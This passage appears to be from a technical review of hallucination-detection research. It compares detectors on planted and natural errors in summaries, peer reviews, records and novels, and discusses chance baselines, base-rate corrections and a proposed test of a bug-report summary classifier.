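Nirujan and colleagues don't report hit@1 for their classifier, but we can estimate it from the classifier's precision and recall. If the test set has the same mix of sections as the full data, Ministral-3B flags the right section for about 74% of the planted errors, 32 percentage points more than it would by always naming the steps. About 97% of its section flags are correct. It locates errors clearly better than chance, and its main weakness is that it misses some errors entirely. This is the reverse of the problem that Chen and colleagues warn about.

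Most of the nine prompted set-ups, including all three with Mistral-7B, scored below a baseline that flags all three sections in every summary. That baseline would get a section macro-F1 of about 0.28 on the full dataset.

A span detector needs a different chance rate, based on section length. The steps contain 16 of the 29 words in the cookie summary, including headings, so a detector that marked one word at random would hit the steps 55% of the time. On summaries with long lists of steps, even a poor span detector would often seem to find the right section. Reporting the lift for each section separately would show this, because random marks would rarely hit the short expected behaviour section.

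### When the whole conclusion is wrong

Planted errors have clear boundaries because someone put them there. To see whether other errors do too, Chen and colleagues took 40 wrong answers from MedHallu, a medical dataset, and had three language models mark the faulty words. The models agreed closely, with an average pairwise span-F1 of 0.87. A human expert then reviewed 18 of the marked spans, fully accepting only one and partly accepting another.

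Most of these answers reversed a whole conclusion. In one, the source found that the type of tibial component, a part of an artificial knee, affects alignment, but the answer stated that it has no significant effect and that the design of the femoral component is decisive. The error spans the whole statement, so the choice of which words to mark is somewhat arbitrary. The three models may have agreed because they tend to make that choice in the same way, which would make their agreement a poor substitute for human review.

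The test is small and relies on one expert, so it can't show whether experts would agree with each other. Chen and colleagues call the errors natural, but MedHallu's wrong answers come from a language model that was told to write them. Accidental errors in summaries may be less sweeping.

Section labels might still locate errors like these. Suppose the cookie summary gives the actual behaviour as "The setting works correctly and the box stays ticked". One annotator might mark "correctly", another "stays ticked" and a third the whole sentence, but all three would choose the same section. This is an inference, since the medical statements have no sections and Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

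The pilot by Nirujan and colleagues offers some indirect support, because its annotators agreed well when they labelled whole sections of real summaries. People can therefore judge sections consistently without deciding which words are wrong. But the pilot had no separate label for reversed conclusions, so we don't know how well its annotators agreed on those errors.

Section labels would be less helpful if a reversal affected several sections. A summary that got the bug completely wrong could misstate both the actual and the expected behaviour, and hit@1 would still count a hit if the detector flagged only one of them. Recall over all faulty sections would account for the one it missed.

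### Wide markings and doubtful labels

Huang and Lane examined where a prompted detector, GPT-5-mini with reasoning, went wrong on SHAM-Bench. People had marked 10,066 spans in the benchmark's texts, and the detector's markings overlapped 7,542 of them, or 74.9%. They conclude that many apparent localisation errors are disagreements about where a span starts and ends.

But the disagreements are large. When the detector marked too much, its span was on average 23 words longer than the human one. If it added 23 words to "clear the cache", it would mark 26 of the 29 words in the cookie summary and flag at least two sections. When it marked too little, its span was on average 31 words shorter. The 74.9% also lacks a chance baseline, and a detector that marked every word would reach 100%.

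That leaves 2,524 spans that the detector missed completely. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort them by cause:

| Cause | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If the first figure is right, about 1,600 of the misses were not detector errors. Leaving those spans out would raise the share the detector found from 75% to about 89%.

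The 64% is uncertain, partly because the category is broad. It includes acceptable paraphrases, modest inferences, duplicate spans and fragments, as well as text that the source directly supports. Annotators and detectors often disagree about what counts as a modest inference. No person checked GPT-5.4's decisions, and it may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini, since both come from OpenAI. Huang and Lane describe the proportions as approximate.

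GPT-5.4 also reviewed only the misses. If it had reviewed a sample of the 7,542 overlapping spans, it might have judged many of them to be labelling errors too, and the detector would deserve less credit for finding them. A blind human review of both groups would show how much of the apparent failure comes from the labels.

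## Performance on real errors and unfamiliar documents

Most of the scores so far come from test data that researchers made in the same way as the training data. In practice, a detector has to find a summariser's own mistakes, often in documents unlike those in its training data.

*Mycelium* sorts benchmarks by the origin of their errors. A model makes natural errors while doing its normal task, while researchers plant synthetic errors. Semi-natural errors are real mistakes that researchers provoke, for example by having a model answer questions without the document that contains the answers. A detector's score on planted errors may not predict its score on natural ones, because the planting method determines which errors the benchmark contains. Xu and colleagues, who trained their detector on planted errors, concede that such data lacks the variety of natural errors, but add that the mix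 of natural errors is hard to control.

### Summaries from three datasets

Huang and Lane built SHAM-Bench to test whether detectors work across different kinds of text. Its 6,461 examples, in which people marked the hallucinated words, cover six tasks: summarisation, translation, writing biographies, answering questions with a source document, answering questions without one, and writing articles from structured records.

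The summaries come from three datasets. Those in RAGTruth are mostly free of errors. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 750 summaries by ten language models, selected because existing detectors disagreed on them. A 2021 dataset by Zhou and colleagues contains very short summaries written by systems that predate LLMs.

Huang and Lane tested seven detectors, five of which mark words. The table shows their span-F1 on the summaries, with an estimate for a detector that never marks anything.

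| Detector | Training data | RAGTruth | FaithBench | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth detector (13B) | RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 |
| LettuceDetect-large | RAGTruth | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 |
| FAVA (7B) | Planted errors | 0.761 | 0.310 | 0.228 |
| PsiloQA detector | Provoked errors | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.547 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | None for this task | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 |
| Marking nothing (estimate) | – | 0.75 | 0.23–0.43 | 0.09 |

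The RAGTruth detector's score falls from 0.835 on its own dataset to 0.323 on FaithBench, but part of this drop is unrelated to how well it detects errors. Huang and Lane score each text separately and average the results. A detector apparently gets 1 on a clean text if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything, so one that never marks a word would get a score equal to the share of clean texts.

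For FaithBench, the share of summaries without errors depends on the definition of an error. Bao and colleagues' annotators could label a span as unwanted, questionable, or benign (unsupported but true or sensible). About 23% of the summaries have no marked spans, and 43% have none marked as unwanted. The estimate for RAGTruth is indirect. Olmo3-7B-Think, with an automatically tuned prompt, had a precision, recall and F1 of about 0.75 on the RAGTruth summaries, as it would if it marked almost nothing and about three quarters of the summaries were clean.

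The RAGTruth detector beats the empty answer by about nine points on RAGTruth summaries and may not beat it at all on FaithBench. GPT-5-mini does much worse than the empty answer on RAGTruth because it marks words in many clean summaries. On FaithBench, it has higher precision than the RAGTruth detector (0.51 against 0.35) and slightly higher recall (0.36 against 0.32), so its lead there doesn't come simply from marking more text.

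The RAGTruth detector averages 0.518 over all six tasks, and GPT-5-mini averages 0.498. But RAGTruth supplies 41% of the benchmark, including all the examples for two tasks and some of the summaries. On the three tasks without RAGTruth data, GPT-5-mini averages 0.454 and the RAGTruth detector 0.373. GPT-5-mini's scores also vary less across tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the RAGTruth detector.

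Much of that steadiness depends on reasoning. Without it, GPT-5-mini averages 0.425. The effect is larger for the small model Qwen3-4B, which rises from 0.298 to 0.442 with reasoning. The share of clean texts it left unmarked also rose, from about 13% to about 67%.

### Articles written from records

Of the SHAM-Bench tasks, the record task has the input most like a document with fields. A model writes a short article from a business's details in JSON, and the detector checks the article against that record. A detector that marked nothing would score about 0.36 on this task, by the same indirect estimate.

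| Detector | Span-F1 | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth detector | 0.654 | 0.752 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.614 | 0.717 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.528 | 0.635 |
| GPT-5-mini without reasoning | 0.321 | 0.447 |
| MiniCheck-7B | – | 0.492 |
| AlignScore | – | 0.290 |
| FAVA | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| PsiloQA detector | 0.089 | 0.214 |

AlignScore, a small model that scores how well a source supports each sentence, does well on ordinary prose but scores below the empty answer here. Its precision is 0.247, so it flags many correct sentences. Huang and Lane suggest that its training never included JSON as evidence, so it rates claims based on JSON as unsupported. MiniCheck does the same job with a larger base model, which was probably pretrained on more structured data.

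Some of the errors in these articles come from empty fields. In one case, the record had no value for a restaurant's ambience, but the article described it as "casual". In others, the record didn't specify an amenity, and the article described the restaurant as lacking it. A bug report summariser could make the same mistake by turning a blank "expected behaviour" field into a claim about what the user wanted.

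All 900 test articles come from RAGTruth, and the two best detectors were trained on other articles from that dataset with the same kinds of fields. The results therefore don't show how either detector would handle a bug tracker's fields. The AlignScore and FAVA results show that a detector can do well on prose and still fail on records.

### Detectors reproduce the error rate of their training data

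Huang and Lane found that the amount of text a trained detector marks roughly matches how common errors were in its training data. Errors are rare in RAGTruth's training summaries, and the detector trained on them marks too little text on FaithBench and Zhou. The PsiloQA detector has the opposite bias, because 96% of its training examples contain a hallucination. On RAGTruth's question answering, it marks so much correct text that its precision is 0.05. The same bias helps on the Zhou summaries, 91% of which contain an error.

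If the errors themselves look the same in both places, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let p be the share of faulty texts in training and q the share in use. The odds that a text is faulty become

odds in use = odds from the detector × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose half of the training summaries were faulty and the detector gives a new summary a 0.9 probability of containing an error, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one summary in ten is faulty in actual use, the correction multiplies those odds by 1/9, which makes them even, so the real probability is 0.5.

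About half of the summaries in the bug report data contain an error, so that classifier would need such a correction for any summariser that errs much more or less often. A team can estimate q by checking a few hundred summaries by hand and then adjust the threshold. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help with unfamiliar kinds of error, which may get low scores at any error rate. Huang and Lane recommend including enough rare error types in the training data while keeping or modelling the error rate expected in use.

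### Summaries chosen because they are difficult

FaithBench tests older detectors on real errors, excluding the obvious cases. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the summaries. Their agreement was sometimes no better than chance when they worked alone, but rose substantially after discussion.

Bao and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if it had an unwanted or questionable span. The best detector, RAGAS with GPT-4o, breaks a summary into claims before checking it. It reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o got 56.2% when it judged the whole summary, so splitting improved the verdict here. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, got 61.2%. Most detectors' main error was labelling summaries with unwanted hallucinations as consistent.

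The way FaithBench's summaries were selected lowers these scores. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which GPT-4o and four other detectors disagreed, so at least one of the five was wrong about each summary. FaithBench is therefore a poor guide to average accuracy. It is more informative about detectors not used in the selection, such as o1-mini or Xu and colleagues' HAD, which scored 51.9%.

### Peer reviews with planted errors

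HalluPeer, by Lin and colleagues, tests the same three abilities as the bug report study: detecting an error, naming its type and marking its place. The texts are peer reviews rather than summaries, and a detector has to check them against a long technical paper. These are the results on planted errors in NeurIPS 2024 reviews:

| Task | GPT-5.2, prompted | Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned |
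|---|---|---|---|
| Does the review contain an error? (F1) | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Does the sentence contain an error? (F1) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Which of nine types is it? (macro-F1) | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Which words are wrong? (exact span-F1) | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.2 scored 0.68 on whole reviews, close to the 0.67 it would get by flagging every review. It did better on single sentences, where it didn't have to search a whole review for one error.

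The gap between fine-tuned and prompted models in identifying error types probably overstates the difference in their understanding. The correct label is the type of error that a model was told to insert, and some types are similar, such as "hyperbole" and "overgeneralisation". Fine-tuning teaches a model how this scheme separates them, which a prompted model can only guess. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66 on wrong numbers, where the label is obvious, and 0.15 on hyperbole.

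Lin and colleagues also truncated training inputs to 4,096 tokens, which is too short for most conference papers. The fine-tuned models must therefore have learned either from selected passages or partly from the wording of the reviews.

To test performance on unfamiliar data, Lin and colleagues trained on reviews from one conference and tested on reviews from another, ICLR. The table shows Qwen3-32B's results on this test and on the earlier one, which used errors planted by other models.

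| Training reviews | Test reviews | Errors in test planted by | Review F1 | Type macro-F1 | Exact span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | NeurIPS | Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| ICLR | NeurIPS | Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| NeurIPS | ICLR | Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| NeurIPS | NeurIPS | Mistral-Small-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| NeurIPS | NeurIPS | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

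The scores hardly change, but both conferences cover machine learning, and all three models that planted errors followed the same instructions for the same list of error types. These tests therefore don't show that the detector can find errors that weren't planted.

### Twenty real errors in 1,161 reviews

To test detectors on real errors, Lin and colleagues used 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews, in which experts had found 20 hallucinations. The fine-tuned detectors had been trained only on errors planted in ICLR reviews.

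| Detector | Real errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 of 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 of 20 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 of 20 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 of 20 | 388 | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 of 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 of 20 | 3 | 85% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B found every real error, which is good evidence that training on planted errors can carry over to real ones. It also flagged 252 of the 1,141 clean reviews, a false positive rate of 22.1%. Only 20 of its 272 flags were correct, so about 13 in 14 were false alarms.

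On the planted test, the same detector had a precision of 0.87. Most of the difference comes from how rare real errors are. If p is the share of texts with an error, then

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

With a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 22.1%, precision depends on p as follows:

| Share of texts with an error | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
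| 10% | 33% |
| 1.7% | 7% |

The false positive rate was also higher on the real reviews than on the planted test, where it was about 13%. The clean reviews in that test may have been easier to classify, because Lin and colleagues had selected reviews that agreed with the final assessment of the paper. Even with a 13% false positive rate, precision on the real reviews would have been only about 12%.

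Lin and colleagues ran a fine-tuned detector on 13,803 real reviews and inspected 200 of its flags. They confirmed 11 (5.5%) as errors. In one, a reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2. Some false alarms came from reviewers accurately quoting an exaggerated claim in the paper. A bug report detector could similarly flag a summary that accurately repeats a user's wrong belief.

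Claude Opus 4.7 missed three of the 20 real errors but raised only three false alarms. With so few errors, the difference in recall is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 83% to 100% for the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and 62% to 97% for Claude. The difference in false alarms is far too large to be due to chance. Lin and colleagues propose using their detector as a first filter, with a person or a stronger model checking what it flags. A person would have to check 252 more flags than Claude's 20 to find three more errors.

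Lin and colleagues report HalluPeer results for GPT-5.2 only on planted errors and for Claude Opus 4.7 only on real ones, so the comparisons don't show that fine-tuning works better on one kind of error and prompting on the other. On real reviews, they also tested only whether a review contained an error, so they didn't measure how well the detector marks the words or names the type of a real error.

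### Removing the fact from the source

In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) planted hallucinations by changing the source, whereas researchers usually change the summary. They used transcripts of medical consultations and the clinical notes that summarize them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the individual facts in each note, selected some of them and rewrote the transcript to remove every mention of those facts. The note stayed the same, so if the transcript no longer mentions knee pain, "knee pain" in the note becomes a hallucination.

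Leave-N-out, where N is the number of facts removed, contains 570 altered transcripts. Medical scribes checked them and corrected 428 lines, or about 0.75 per transcript.

In the cookie example, a program would start from a correct summary and delete "it should have stayed ticked" from the user's report, leaving the expected behaviour in the summary without support. In the bug report data, a model rewrote only the faulty section, so a difference in style could reveal the error. Leaving the summary unaltered avoids this problem. However, edits to the source could still reveal the error, because a transcript with more facts removed has also been rewritten more.

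BN and colleagues also had scribes label natural errors in notes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and two Llama 3.1 models. They calculated the correlation between each detector's score and the number of errors, ignoring the correlation's sign.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE (entailment model on extracted claims) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Facts from both texts, compared by Claude | 0.43 | 0.36 |
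| Facts from both texts, compared by BioBERT | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Claude asked for a count of errors | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| SummaC (entailment model on sentences) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Claude asked for a list of errors | 0.13 | 0.23 |

FENICE scores best on planted errors, so a team choosing a detector by that test would pick it, but it is almost useless on natural errors. Asking Claude for a list scores worst on planted errors but beats FENICE on natural ones. The two methods that extract facts from both texts before comparing them hold up best.

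BN and colleagues suggest that FENICE responds to the large changes in the rewritten transcripts and misses subtler natural errors. The two datasets also contain different errors, because removing a fact only creates unsupported statements, while the natural errors include misunderstandings and unwarranted inferences. In the cookie example, a misunderstanding might be describing the box the user ticked as a different setting.

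The paper describes its methods as generalising well, which is true only in relative terms. A correlation of 0.37 means the score accounts for about 14% of the variation in the number of errors. The test also measures only how well a method counts errors, so a method could get the number right while pointing at the wrong sentences.

### Longer documents and newer models

*LongNovel* compares fine-tuned and prompted models on summaries of novels. Its training data include errors that models made on their own and other models labelled, as well as errors planted in human-written summaries. The training texts have up to about 32,000 tokens, so the texts in the two longest test groups are longer than any in training. The table shows balanced accuracy for deciding whether a summary contains a hallucination.

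| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on models' own errors | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on both kinds | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| GPT-5.2-chat, prompted | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, prompted | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |

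The fully trained 8B model kept its accuracy on texts three times longer than those it was trained on. It roughly matched GPT-5.2-chat and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, but DeepSeek-v4-flash, which had no training for the task, was ahead at every length. The longest groups had only 100 summaries each, so leads of a few points there mean little.

Adding planted errors to the training data raised accuracy at 16,000 tokens by almost 20 points. The test set contains both planted errors from the same pipeline and models' own errors, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on the two separately, so the gain may be mostly on the planted ones.

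Together with the peer reviews, these results weaken the case for fine-tuning as the default. Small fine-tuned models clearly beat the same models when those are only prompted, but the best prompted models can match or beat the fine-tuned ones on unfamiliar material. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### The bug report classifier has no such test yet

Nirujan and colleagues tested their classifier only on the 1,354 cases from their own pipeline, and no later study seems to have tested it on real summaries with human labels as of early December 2026. The classifier's section-level macro-F1 of 0.83 therefore measures its performance on planted errors in Mozilla reports, with source paragraphs written by a language model.

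A first test would take little work, because the pilot already provides 80 reports with real summaries and human labels for each section. These reports come from the unstructured part of BugsRepo, so the test would also show how the classifier handles users' own writing. The label "fabricated" corresponds roughly to an addition and "incomplete" to a removal.

With the pilot's estimated 59 fabricated and 230 incomplete sections, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points for a recall of 90% on fabricated sections and about six for a recall of 38% on incomplete ones. The actual margins would be somewhat wider because each report appears twice, at two summary lengths. The results would still be precise enough to show whether the classifier finds most real additions and whether it misses real omissions as often as planted ones.
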